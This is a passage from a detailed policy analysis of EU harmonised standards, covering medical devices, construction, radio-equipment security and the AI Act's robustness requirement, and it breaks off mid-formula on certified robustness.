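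The German federal court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the directive required of a notified body. The EU court's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (February 2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The judges also said that notified bodies are involved in order to protect patients, but left national law to decide when patients can claim damages. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim later that year. In 2021 an appeal court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other women.

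The Luxembourg ruling required a notified body to investigate further once it had grounds for suspicion. But an auditor who announces visits in advance and reads only the quality documents is unlikely to find such grounds if the company is falsifying those documents.

A better standard would have made no difference here, because the industrial silicone PIP used already failed the quality standards for implants, and the company concealed its use. The checks were weak mostly because the procedure focused on the manufacturer's quality system and did not generally require anyone to open an implant. Such an audit can show that a company has sensible procedures and orderly records, but not that the records are true. This matters for the AI Act because the first standard the Commission has cited under it also concerns quality management.

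Regulation (EU) 2017/745, which has applied since May 2021, closed much of the gap. Notified bodies must now carry out unannounced audits of manufacturers of higher-risk devices at least once every five years and test samples of their products. For the riskiest class, which includes breast implants, they must also test essential materials. Where appropriate, they must check that the quantities of these materials bought match the number of finished devices, as Schmitt said TÜV Rheinland should have done.

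The stricter regime has been slow and expensive to run. Smith notes continuing delays in obtaining CE marks under it and in producing its harmonised standards. In December 2025 the European Commission published an evaluation of the law (*Executive Summary of the Evaluation*, 2025) and a proposal to simplify the rules and reduce their burden.

### Construction standards and the citation backlog

Construction products follow an unusual version of the New Approach. A harmonised standard for insulation or cement mainly specifies how to measure and declare the product's performance, and each member state decides what performance its buildings need. Under the 2011 Construction Products Regulation, once the Commission has cited a standard for a product, the manufacturer must use it to declare performance and affix the CE marking, whereas a maker of power presses can choose whether to use a harmonised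 standard.

Because harmonised construction standards are compulsory, a gap in one is harder to work around. In 2014, the Court of Justice ruled under the previous construction law that Germany could not demand extra national approvals for products that harmonised standards already covered. Germany thought the standards were incomplete, but the judges held that it should have used the procedures for challenging them.

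In October 2016, the James Elliott judgment, which arose from defective crushed stone under a youth centre in Dublin, established that a cited harmonised standard is part of EU law. The European Commission responded by tightening its checks. It says it revised its template for standardisation requests and wrote guidance for its officials on verifying standards before citation, partly to avoid legal challenges.

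Committees kept submitting standards written to older expectations. Many of the construction standards were based on requests from the 1990s, and some contained performance classes or thresholds that only the Commission could set under the 2011 law. These standards were often technically sound, but the Commission could no longer cite them.

The European Commission's *Standardisation*, a web page that tracks its reviews of EU law, puts the backlog of uncited harmonised standards at 596 across all sectors around 2017. In its 2022 proposal for a new law, the Commission admitted that it had been able to cite almost none of the construction standards submitted in recent years, mainly because of legal deficiencies. More than 400 older construction standards stayed on the list of cited standards, and manufacturers had to keep using them even where engineers had agreed on newer versions.

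Smith reports, for example, that the revision of the main cement standard, EN 197-1, has dragged on for over a decade and forced the industry to look for alternatives. Producers wanted to sell cements with less clinker, the ingredient responsible for most of cement's carbon emissions. In 2021 CEN published a separate standard for some of these cements, but outside the harmonised system, so it did not lead to a CE marking. Engineers have been testing cement for more than a century, so a lack of technical knowledge cannot explain much of the delay.

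The legal checks have also made small corrections harder. Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, complains in its position paper *From delay to delivery* (2025) that committees must sometimes reopen a whole standard to amend one part. Revising an older standard also means updating it to meet newer legal requirements. Orgalim cites cases, which it calls anecdotal evidence, where replacing a harmonised standard with the latest international version took up to ten years.

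The EU replaced its 2011 construction law in November 2024 with Regulation (EU) 2024/3110, most of which has applied since January 2026. The Commission now works through the product families in order of priority and makes each new performance standard compulsory through a separate legal act. If the standards bodies miss a deadline or deliver something inadequate, the Commission can adopt the technical specifications itself. The old standards remain in use until new ones replace them, and parts of the 2011 law will stay in force until January 2040, so clearing up after the backlog could take much longer than the backlog took to form.

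### Radio equipment and the optional password

Connected devices are probably the closest precedent for AI among products under the New Approach. Their security depends largely on software, and part of the hazard comes from attackers, who look at how a device is protected and try something else. Machinery hazards are often more predictable. For example, a hand reaching into a machine doesn't speed up because the manufacturer has moved the light curtain, the sensor that detects it.

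In October 2021 the Commission activated three dormant requirements in the Radio Equipment Directive: equipment must not harm the network, must protect personal data and privacy, and must support protection against fraud. They cover most radio devices that can connect to the internet, although the fraud requirement applies only to those that handle money. The UK government's *Regulation (EU) 2022/30 factsheet* explains that toys, childcare products and wearables that can process personal data must protect it even if they never go online.

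The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in August 2022, and they produced EN 18031, which has one part for each of the three requirements. The requirements took effect on 1 August 2025, a year later than first planned. Smith says that until the Commission cited the standards in January 2025, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive assessment by a notified body.

EN 18031 lists mechanisms that a device may need, such as access control, authentication and secure updates. For each one, the manufacturer works through a decision tree to find out whether the device needs it, documents how the device implements it, and tests whether the implementation is complete and works. The result is a set of passes and fails rather than a measurement of how secure the device is. It includes no equivalent of a light curtain's hourly failure rate, because nobody has a meaningful figure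 for how often someone will attack a device such as a baby monitor or how skilled the attacker will be.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025) gives the reasons for the restrictions. The simplest is that all three parts of the standard allowed manufacturers to let users go without a password. The Commission concluded that this left the authentication risks unaddressed, so a device loses the presumption of conformity if its user can choose not to set and use a password.

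Surprisingly, this option survived the drafting, the public enquiry and the national vote, even though the hazard was well known and the remedy was cheap. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers by trying about sixty common default logins.

The Commission also found that, for toys and childcare equipment, the standard accepted several forms of access control, including an open category called "others", some of which might not work with parental control. A device that does not ensure control by a parent or guardian is therefore not presumed to meet the privacy requirement.

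For equipment that handles money, the standard listed four ways to secure software updates: digital signatures, secure communication, access control or "others". The Commission considered that no single method was enough to protect financial assets. It also excluded the "rationale" and "guidance" sections of all three parts from the presumption of conformity, because they give explanations and examples without setting specifications.

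The effect on a manufacturer depends on the device. Where a restriction applies, the manufacturer needs a notified body, according to the checklist for these assessments from NIST (2025), the US standards institute. The Spanish government's *Guia aplicacion EN 18031* advises that the password restriction does not apply if the manufacturer disregards the no-password option. A company whose Wi-Fi baby monitor requires a password and gives parents control of access can still rely on the standard and assess the monitor itself. A company that makes a payment device cannot avoid the restriction on updates, because it applies whichever of the four methods the company chooses.

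In some ways the system worked well here. The Commission found the faults before manufacturers could rely on the standards for the new requirements, whereas the visibility clause for earth-moving machinery stayed in force until people had died. The Commission also kept the useful parts of the standards, so most manufacturers did not need an outside assessment.

But a reviewer could find these faults by reading the text, since anyone who knows a little about security can see that an optional password is a bad idea. It would be much harder to tell from the text whether a test of, say, update security will catch an attack that nobody has tried yet. EN 18031 also requires, with some exceptions, that equipment contain no publicly known exploitable vulnerabilities. An unchanged router can meet that requirement on the day of its assessment and fail it a week later because a researcher has published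 a new flaw.

### The first Cyber Resilience Act standard

The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 extends security requirements to most hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network. It takes full effect in December 2027. Manufacturers must also deal with vulnerabilities for a period after sale, so the law accounts for changes after a product is assessed.

The Commission requested standards for the Cyber Resilience Act in February 2025, and the first one appeared on 18 November 2026. The Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* describes it as a set of generic principles for managing security from design to the end of support. It is meant to help manufacturers organise their processes so that others can audit them. Like ISO 12100 in machinery, it offers a method, and following it would not prove that a particular router is secure.

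More detailed standards for types of product will have to do that. Over 30 standards are in preparation altogether. SC Media UK's *EU cyber resilience act standards move forward* reports that ETSI released 17 drafts on 13 August 2026, covering products such as operating systems, routers, antivirus software and internet-connected toys, with final versions due by December.

The Commission's announcement of the first standard does not mention a citation in the Official Journal, and without one the standard gives no presumption of conformity. The timetable for the others is tight. On average, a finished standard takes three months to reach the Commission, which takes another eleven to cite it, according to the Council of the European Union's *Towards a future-proof EU Standardisation Regulation* (2025), a set of slides for national officials. At that pace, a standard that ETSI adopted in December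 2026 would be cited in about February 2028, two months after the law takes full effect. The Commission can move faster, as it did when it cited EN 18031 about five months after publication. If it doesn't, makers of some of the more sensitive products, such as password managers and routers, may need an outside assessment that they could have avoided by using a cited standard.

### What the Commission's evaluations found

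The Commission has reviewed both of the general laws behind the system. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of the New Legislative Framework* (2022) concluded that the framework had achieved all four of its specific objectives, which were to reinforce the New Approach, make EU product laws more consistent, strengthen conformity assessment, and make the CE marking clearer and more credible. Reducing injuries was not among them. As with machinery, the Commission found it hard to separate the framework's effects from those of the individual laws, and it could not quantify the main benefits. It added that the framework's effectiveness may depend on standards being delivered promptly.

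The weaknesses the European Commission identified in 2022 mostly concerned products that change after they go on the market, because the framework concentrates on the moment of market entry. The Commission said that a "more dynamic notion of compliance" might be necessary, but it was writing about the circular economy, in which firms repair, modify and resell goods. On digital products, it suggested only that it might be useful to explore whether the framework should address the challenges they raise. That was a rather mild conclusion, since many products already received software updates after sale.

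The review of the standardisation law was more critical. In the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025), the Commission called the process "much too slow", even though it had become considerably faster. The slides from the Council of the European Union break down the time in years:

| Stage | Before the 2012 Regulation | 2024 evaluation |
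|---|---|---|
| Commission adopts the request | 0.8 to 1 | 1.7 |
| Standards bodies accept it | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Drafting | 2.9 to 5 | 3.1 |
| Standard reaches the Commission | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| Citation | no figure | 0.9 |
| Total | 9.5 to 11.8 | 6.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from standards bodies submitting finished standards to the Commission sooner, which now takes them a few months instead of more than five years. Drafting may not have become any faster, since it takes about as long as the lower of the two earlier estimates. The Commission's first step has become slower. The earlier totals leave out citation, so the full process must have taken even longer.

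EN 18031 took about two and a half years to go from request to citation, compared with an average of about 4.4 years for the same stages in the table. Some of that speed probably came from a fixed legal deadline, even though it had already been postponed by a year. The faster pace may also have contributed to the restrictions.

The European Commission lists "recurrent quality issues in draft standards" among the causes of delay, along with the legal checks it introduced after the court rulings. It says that when it relied on outside consultants to review standards, finished texts were commonly rejected or sent back for revision. A committee can therefore spend three years reaching consensus on a standard that never gains legal effect.

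The evaluation also found that most of the harmonised standards on the list are more than five years old. That may be fine for a standard on press guards, but it is a long time in software security. The European Commission says the system struggles to deliver in emerging areas of technology and that the pool of technical experts is ageing. It also calls the formal objection procedure too long, cumbersome and inefficient.

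### The case for keeping the system

Industry groups accept much of this criticism but think the basic method is sound. BusinessEurope's *The New Legislative Framework (NLF) evaluation* calls the framework "a great success" and considers it broadly fit for digital products. The European Commission's *REFIT Scoreboard* records that in 2021 an expert group advising the Commission on simplifying laws made nine suggestions, the first of which was to keep the harmonised standards system.

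One of their better arguments is that only a small number of harmonised standards have led to well-known disputes, out of about 3,600 across all sectors (a Commission figure cited by Orgalim). Most seem to do their job without anyone outside the industry hearing of them. I would expect a system that was failing generally to produce far more trouble.

Still, a lack of disputes is weaker evidence than it seems, because a standard can be flawed without inspectors challenging it, as the earth-moving machinery case showed. Orgalim does not report how many standards have been challenged or independently checked.

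The other main argument, that detailed legislation was slower, was true before 1985. It is less decisive today because the realistic alternative is now common specifications, which the Commission can adopt without a new law or a unanimous vote. The Commission points out that the EU has already chosen common specifications as the primary method for its health data law.

Orgalim replies that common specifications are not necessarily faster and would draw scarce experts away from the standards committees. It also fears that some companies might obstruct a standard because they expect the Commission's version to suit them better. Orgalim's members have an interest in keeping the work in committees where industry is strong, but the point about experts is hard to dismiss, because the Commission would need many of the same people to write a good specification for cement or router security.

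Orgalim is also right that the committees are responsible for only part of the delay. Drafting takes about half of the six years, and the Commission spends much of the rest preparing requests and citing standards. Orgalim wants a binding limit of 9 to 12 months for preparing a request, which now takes 1.7 years on average. It opposes penalties for late drafting, arguing that they would favour speed over quality and consensus.

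The Commission's proposal of October 2026 keeps the public-private partnership but reduces the three standards bodies' control over it. Besides the deadlines and interim documents, it would allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the system, under certain conditions, and let other organisations contribute to urgent or highly specialised technical work, according to EUbusiness. These changes could help most in fields such as cybersecurity, where much of the expertise is outside the traditional committees, but they would help less in a field where experts have not yet agreed on what to test.

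## What does the AI Act require for robustness, and which standards exist?

Article 15 of the AI Act requires robustness, alongside accuracy and cybersecurity. It applies to the provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Like the machinery law's rule on mower guards, Article 15 contains no number and no test. A committee eventually supplied the number for mowers, but none has yet supplied anything comparable for robustness. At the start of December 2026, the project to write the robustness standard was officially four months old.

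### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Suppose a company sells a facial recognition system that football clubs use to spot banned supporters at the gate.

Paragraph 1 requires the system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its life. The appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and on the generally acknowledged state of the art, which Article 8 applies to all the technical requirements. A club can probably tolerate more false alarms if a steward compares every match with a photograph before turning anyone away than if the gate locks automatically. Consistency is a harder demand, because the system has to work both in August and in January, when half the crowd is wearing hats and scarves.

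Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to work with bodies such as metrology institutes to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but nobody has to use the results. Lawmakers probably included this paragraph because engineers had no accepted way to measure an appropriate level of robustness.

Paragraph 3 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The choice of metric matters. If the system wrongly matches one innocent visitor in a thousand, the provider can advertise a figure of 99.9%, even though a crowd of 30,000 will produce about 30 false alarms. That figure also doesn't measure how many banned supporters the system misses. Paragraph 3 does not cover robustness. Article 13 requires the provider to describe the level of robustness it tested for, and any known circumstances that could affect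 it, but prescribes no metric, so a club may be unable to compare two suppliers.

Paragraph 4 contains most of what the Act requires for robustness. A high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its surroundings, particularly those that come from its interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, which can include redundancy, such as backup and fail-safe plans. At the stadium, a second camera could take over if the first one breaks, and the gate could switch to manual checks when the light is too poor.

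Redundancy works well for valves and relays, but it helps less against a model's own errors, because two copies of the same model will make the same mistake on the same picture. Even models from different suppliers often share errors if they were trained on similar data. A useful backup, such as a steward with a photograph, probably has to work on a different principle.

Paragraphs 1 and 4 are also hard to reconcile. An "appropriate" level depends on what the system is for, whereas "as resilient as possible" sounds like a duty to make every possible improvement. It is therefore unclear which applies when a further improvement is possible but expensive. Article 8 probably limits both requirements to the state of the art, in which case what providers must do would depend almost entirely on what counts as the state of the art.

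The rest of paragraph 4 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after sale to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if the stadium system adds every confirmed match to its stored pictures, a steward who carelessly confirms a wrong match adds an innocent person's face to a banned supporter's file. The system is then more likely to stop that person again, and each stop can add another wrong picture.

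Paragraph 5 requires the system to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. It lists several AI-specific attacks, including inputs designed to cause the model to make mistakes and tampering with the training data.

### Accidents and attacks

Machine-learning researchers call those inputs adversarial examples and usually treat them as a robustness problem, but EU lawmakers put them under cybersecurity. At the stadium, paragraph 4 covers ordinary sunglasses and low winter sun, while paragraph 5 covers spectacle frames printed with a pattern designed to make the system mistake the wearer for someone else. The underlying weakness in the model may be the same in both cases, such as relying too heavily on the area around the eyes.

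The division makes some sense, because nobody can estimate how often someone will print the frames, whereas a club can estimate how many supporters wear sunglasses. Security specialists are also used to opponents who adapt. But the division has awkward effects on the standards.

JTC 21, the AI committee CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, has to address the same weakness in two documents, a robustness standard and a draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282. If the Commission cites the cybersecurity standard first, the stadium company could have the presumption of conformity for the printed frames but not for the sunglasses. The remedies can also conflict, because training a model to resist adversarial examples often makes it somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures. A company that follows each document separately could therefore do better on one and worse on the other.

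Cybersecurity also has routes to the presumption of conformity that are not available for robustness. Under Article 42, a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme can give the presumption for the cybersecurity part of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers it. The Cyber Resilience Act offers a similar route for products that meet its own requirements. Those requirements mostly concern matters such as access control, updates and known vulnerabilities, so meeting them may show little about whether a system can withstand printed spectacles.

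Some cases are hard to classify. A job applicant who hides white text in a CV to get a better score from a screening system is clearly trying to manipulate it. But the employer invited the application, so it is debatable whether this is an attack by an "unauthorised" third party or an inconsistency that arises from interaction with people. The provider has to deal with hidden text either way, but it won't know which standard to consult.

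### Who needs an outside assessor?

Article 40 contains the usual presumption of conformity for systems that follow cited standards. Under Article 43, the type of system determines whether following them also lets the provider avoid assessment by a notified body.

| Type of system | Provider follows cited standards covering all the technical requirements | Standards are missing, or provider does not follow them |
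|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as facial recognition | Provider may assess itself | Notified body |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and exam marking | Provider assesses itself | Provider assesses itself |
| AI in products with their own safety law, such as toys and medical devices | Procedure in the product's own law | Same procedure, but without any right to self-assessment that depends on following standards |

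A missing robustness standard therefore affects companies very differently. It means the stadium company has to use a notified body, even if the Commission has cited standards for everything else. If the Commission cites a standard with a restriction, as it did for radio equipment, the notified body has to assess only the restricted part.

A company that sells CV-screening software can assess its own product whether or not a standard exists. Without one, it has to decide what level of robustness is appropriate, test the product against that level and sign the declaration of conformity. No outsider checks its reasoning before sale. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to such uses, but as the law stands, the lack of a standard means closer scrutiny for facial recognition, while hiring software gets no extra scrutiny and its makers have less guidance.

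In July 2026, lawmakers also reduced the number of products these rules cover. AI in a regulated product can be high-risk if it is a safety component, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrows that term. To count as a safety component, a system must have the intended purpose of preventing or mitigating risks to people or property, and the provider determines that purpose. A system that serves only convenience or performance optimisation does not count. The same law changed how the AI Act applies to machinery.

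Under Article 41, the Commission can adopt common specifications if it has asked for a standard and the standards bodies have refused the request, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate, for instance on fundamental rights. It must also have cited no standard on the subject and not expect to cite one within a reasonable time. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard, and a provider that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal the specifications once it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements.

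For robustness, the deadline condition for adopting common specifications has been met since 2025. The European Commission nevertheless told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any at that stage and might issue guidance to fill the gap. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

### What the Commission ordered

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) is the current request to the standards bodies. It asks for standards in ten areas, the seventh of which is robustness. Its specific instructions on robustness are two sentences long. The standards "shall set up specifications for robustness", and these must "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 15(4)". The instructions therefore refer the committee back to the paragraph it was supposed to make concrete.

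The instructions on accuracy are much more detailed than those on robustness. Standards must require providers to select metrics, declare them, and reliably measure and validate the results, taking account of the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Where justified, the standards must also set out metrics for particular kinds of system. The European Commission could have asked for the same level of detail on robustness, for example by asking for standards that require providers to declare the conditions under which a system's accuracy falls below a stated level.

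In all ten areas, standards must contain test procedures and objectively verifiable criteria where applicable. They must also focus on the specific hazards of high-risk AI, including those of systems that continue to learn after sale. The documents on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity must be coherent with one another, which partly addresses the problem of the sunglasses and the printed frames.

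A standard could satisfy all this without setting any threshold, because the request allows specifications based on technology, process or methodology. For the stadium system, a process-based clause might require the company to list the weather and lighting conditions it expects, test the system in each and record the results. Such a clause would be useful, but two companies could follow it correctly and end up with systems that differ greatly in robustness. The European Commission also accepts that a committee cannot always consider each intended purpose. Standards must at least cover a range of technical solutions that the provider can assess for its own system.

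The request defines the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability that is based on "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience" and accepted as good practice. It need not include the latest research if that is still experimental. Companies therefore do not have to adopt every newly published defence, but if the useful methods are still experimental, the committee has little to put in a standard.

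### Three and a half years of drafts

The Commission first ordered the standards from CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act was final. The deadline was April 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. This gave the two organisations 23 months, although standards take 3.1 years on average to write, and the law was still under negotiation for the first half of those 23 months. In September 2024 they reported significant delays.

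In February 2025, about a dozen officials from the Commission and its Joint Research Centre reviewed all the drafts. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the main problems were the "level of granularity" (detail) of the technical requirements, the way the standards related to one another, and their structure and scope. The concern about detail is understandable for robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the German standards institute's project list from May 2025, describes the draft on accuracy and robustness as part of a framework of "high-level horizontal requirements" with a method for adapting them to particular uses. "Horizontal" means that the same text applies to every sector. Under the Commission's checklist, a standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices, but a high-level requirement that each provider adapts for itself leaves considerable room for them.

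Many companies hoped to use ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on AI management systems, to meet Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. The European Commission judged it unsuitable because its purpose and its definition of "risk" differ fundamentally from the AI Act's. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. If the CV-screening software unfairly rejects older applicants, a manager who follows the ISO approach could concentrate on the risk of a lawsuit, whereas the Act's definition covers the harm to the applicants. The Commission's decision was reasonable, but it meant that JTC 21 had to write its own standard.

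The Commission replaced its request in June 2025 and set a new deadline of 31 August, less than ten weeks later. CEN and CENELEC also missed that deadline.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts (not named in the announcement). The drafts would go to the working groups for information and final comments, then to public enquiry as usual. A standard with a positive enquiry outcome could skip the formal vote. The target for the whole set was the last quarter of 2026.

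Skipping the formal vote may not matter very much, since a vote did not stop the standard for connected devices from letting users go without a password. The treatment of comments is more worrying. Under the accelerated procedure, if there is no vote, CEN-CENELEC will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. A standard could therefore be published with a serious fault that someone had pointed out during the enquiry. That leaves the Commission's reviewers to catch more of the mistakes.

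### The first cited standard

The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286, on quality management. Its enquiry was due to start within weeks of the October 2025 decision. A formal vote seems to have taken place, although it could now be skipped. iTeh's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for the standard, records that a vote on formal approval closed on 11 June 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, according to the Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October.

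EN 18286 changes rather little for robustness, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says that "This standard changes everything". It is a quality management standard for every sector and covers how a provider organises itself, including governance, documentation and control of the system over its life cycle. The Commission's checklist normally excludes requirements on the company, but here Article 17 imposes them, including a duty to have procedures for testing and validation. An auditor can use the standard to check that the stadium company tests its system in the rain and keeps the results, but Article 15 governs whether those results are good enough.

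### Where the robustness standard stands

Outsiders have found it hard to follow the drafts. According to the AI Standards Hub, a British information service, people who do not attend the committee's meetings have had to work out its progress from scattered minutes and work programmes. But the national standards bodies' project lists give a reasonable outline.

Standards work on robustness began as part of a single trustworthiness framework, which DIN lists as starting in March 2024. The framework was meant to cover five of the ten areas in the Commission's request: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. StandICT.eu, a project that supports European work on digital standards, appealed for experts in accuracy and robustness to join the drafting in an undated notice, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*.

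By May 2025 accuracy and robustness were covered in a separate Part 2, prEN 18229-2. A comment period on that draft closed on 6 January 2026, according to ISS, the Serbian standards institute. The stage code in the ISS entry belongs to the preparatory phase, which comes before public enquiry.

The joint draft then disappeared. In July 2026 a Luxembourg government data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), listed the parts of the framework as logging, transparency and human oversight, with transparency now numbered 18229-2. It had no entry for accuracy or robustness, though it covers only the committee's major projects. DIN's entry for Part 2 still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above an abstract about transparency. The change also left a guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, out of date. The non-binding guide, meant to help companies with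 robustness until the standards arrive, singles out prEN 18229-2 as a particularly important reference.

On 4 August 2026 new projects began for Part 4 on accuracy (DIN) and Part 5 on robustness (DIN). The robustness standard is now prEN 18229-5. Its entry gives no stage or expected date. The committee presumably drew on the joint draft and the comments on it, but there is no sign yet of a public enquiry.

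The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is still a separate standard with the same number. Portail Qualité listed it as under development in July, and in October European Parliament Research reported that every standard except the one on quality management was still under development. It also has no published completion date. Much of the set looks likely to miss the late 2026 target, because even the transparency standard is available from DIN only as a draft dated January 2027.

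The Commission's request also expires on 28 February 2027, less than seven months after the robustness project began. The Commission can extend or replace the request, as it did in 2025, and will almost certainly have to.

### The new dates

Most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed both dates. The rules for listed uses such as hiring and facial recognition now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

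The European Union gives two reasons in the law's preamble: standards were late, and member states were late in setting up national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. Together, these delays had made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers expected. The second delay matters for the stadium company because a provider that cannot rely on a standard needs a notified body, and a country that is running late may not have designated one.

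The Commission proposed linking the start of the rules to the availability of standards or other support. The final law instead sets fixed dates, so Article 15 will apply to the stadium system in December 2027 whether or not a robustness standard is ready.

As a rough guide, EN 18286 took about a year to get from public enquiry to citation. At that pace, a robustness draft would need to enter enquiry around the end of 2026 to be ready for December 2027. Skipping the formal vote could save a few months, but a restriction or rejection by the Commission could easily add more time than that.

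### Slow procedure or nothing to write down?

The delay could come mainly from Europe's procedure for making standards. It could also come from engineers not yet agreeing on what makes an AI system robust, in which case a faster procedure would not help much.

Procedure clearly explains much of the delay. The first deadline would have been unrealistic even for a familiar subject. All ten areas were late, including logging, where deciding which events a system should record requires no new research. JTC 21 is also, according to CEN-CENELEC, the most widely attended effort in European AI standardisation, and consensus takes longer with more participants. The committee also had to work from a law that was changing until 2024, and the Commission's objections to the drafts came only two months before the original deadline.

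But the procedure can move fairly quickly when the text is ready. EN 18286 took just under three and a half years from request to citation, compared with an average of about 4.4 years for the same stages. The Commission cited it three months after adoption, a step that usually takes over a year. If the procedure were the only cause of delay, work on robustness should have been only a little behind.

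The history of the trustworthiness framework is probably the best evidence on this question. Logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness started in the same project under the same rules. The first three continued as numbered parts, but accuracy and robustness, the two that depend most on measurement, started again as new projects in August 2026. Because all five followed the same rules, a slow procedure cannot explain that difference.

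None of the project lists gives a reason for the split, and there are more innocent explanations. The start date in a project list is an administrative fact, and the committee may simply have divided an overlong document, which would fit the Commission's complaint about structure. The appeal for experts suggests a shortage of people who could write these parts, which is different from a shortage of knowledge, although the two are hard to tell apart from outside.

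*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a system's robustness can be assessed only after specifying which aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand, and where it will operate. These depend on the use, the data and the model. A stadium camera has to cope with rain, and CV-screening software with strange formatting, so a single clause covering both will tend to give little guidance on either. The paper argues that the planned standards still aim for breadth and do not yet contain the range of technical options that the Commission asked for.

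*Lost in Vagueness* proposes several layers of standards for AI robustness, much like the A-, B- and C-type standards for machinery. JTC 21 has begun something similar for accuracy with prEN 18281, a draft on evaluating computer vision systems, but the Portail Qualité list contains no equivalent for robustness.

The international standards bodies have already published a series, ISO/IEC 24029, on assessing the robustness of neural networks. These documents describe ways to examine a network but do not establish how robust a system such as a stadium camera has to be. The Commission allows European standards to build on international ones only where those are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach.

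The procedure seems to explain why all the AI standards are late, but the lack of an agreed state of the art is the more likely reason why robustness is among the last. Part 5 should help settle this. If it contains tests and minimum results for particular kinds of system, the knowledge existed and the committee mainly needed time. If it instead requires each provider to choose and document its own disturbances, metrics and thresholds, the committee will have met its deadline by leaving the hardest decision to providers.

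## Can robustness be tested to a pass mark?

To set a pass mark, a committee needs something to measure and a limit for it. For a power press, it can measure stopping times and failure rates. AI engineers use the word "robustness" for several properties, each with its own measure, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

### Faults, new conditions and attacks

Suppose a factory vehicle carries a camera and a neural network that detects people, so that the vehicle stops before it hits anyone.

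The detector has to tolerate faults and noise, such as a dead pixel, a dropped frame or a grainy picture. Testers usually add the fault on purpose and measure how far performance falls. If the detector finds 99% of people in clean pictures and 97% in grainy ones, the drop is two percentage points. This shows the effect of that amount of grain on those pictures, but not the effect of grain combined with a dirty lens. Ten faults, each absent or present at one of three strengths, can combine in more than a million ways. A draft international standard on statistical methods (ISO/IEC, 2025) requires tests of "meaningful combinations" of disturbances, and someone has to decide which ones are meaningful.

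Performance under changed conditions is the ability to cope with data unlike the training data, such as data from people in winter clothing or from a different factory. The usual measure is the gap between the system's scores on familiar and unfamiliar data. The ISO/IEC draft gives the example of a speech recogniser designed for the German of Germany and tested on Austrian German. A good result is evidence that the recogniser will work in Austria, but much weaker evidence that it will work in Switzerland. Even a different mix of users can change the score. If the recogniser gets 95% of men's words right and 85% of women's, it scores 90% with equal numbers of each, but 87% in a workplace where four in five speakers are women.

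Resistance to deliberate attack is the ability to keep giving correct answers when someone chooses inputs to cause mistakes. Testers run a known attack method, limit how much it may alter each input, and count how often the system makes a mistake. A system that withstands this attack might still fail against a better one.

An average score is a useful measure of robustness to noise and weather, because nobody chooses them to make the system fail. A detector that misses people wearing one clothing pattern in 10,000 may be good enough for a factory where people dress as they like, but it offers little protection against someone who can search for that pattern and wear it.

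A sensible pass mark would need a minimum level of performance as well as a maximum drop. If the only requirement were a drop of no more than three points, a detector that goes from finding 70% of people to 68% in the rain would pass, and one that goes from 99% to 94% would fail, although the first misses more than five times as many people in the rain.

### A guarantee within a radius

Attacks can only reveal failures, so researchers have looked for proofs of robustness. A classifier is robust within a radius r of a picture if it gives the same answer for every picture within distance r of it. The usual distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1.

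Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get such a guarantee from a network of any size. The method adds random noise with standard deviation σ to the picture many times, has the network classify each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the network gives that answer with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. The smoothed answer then cannot change within the radius

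R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

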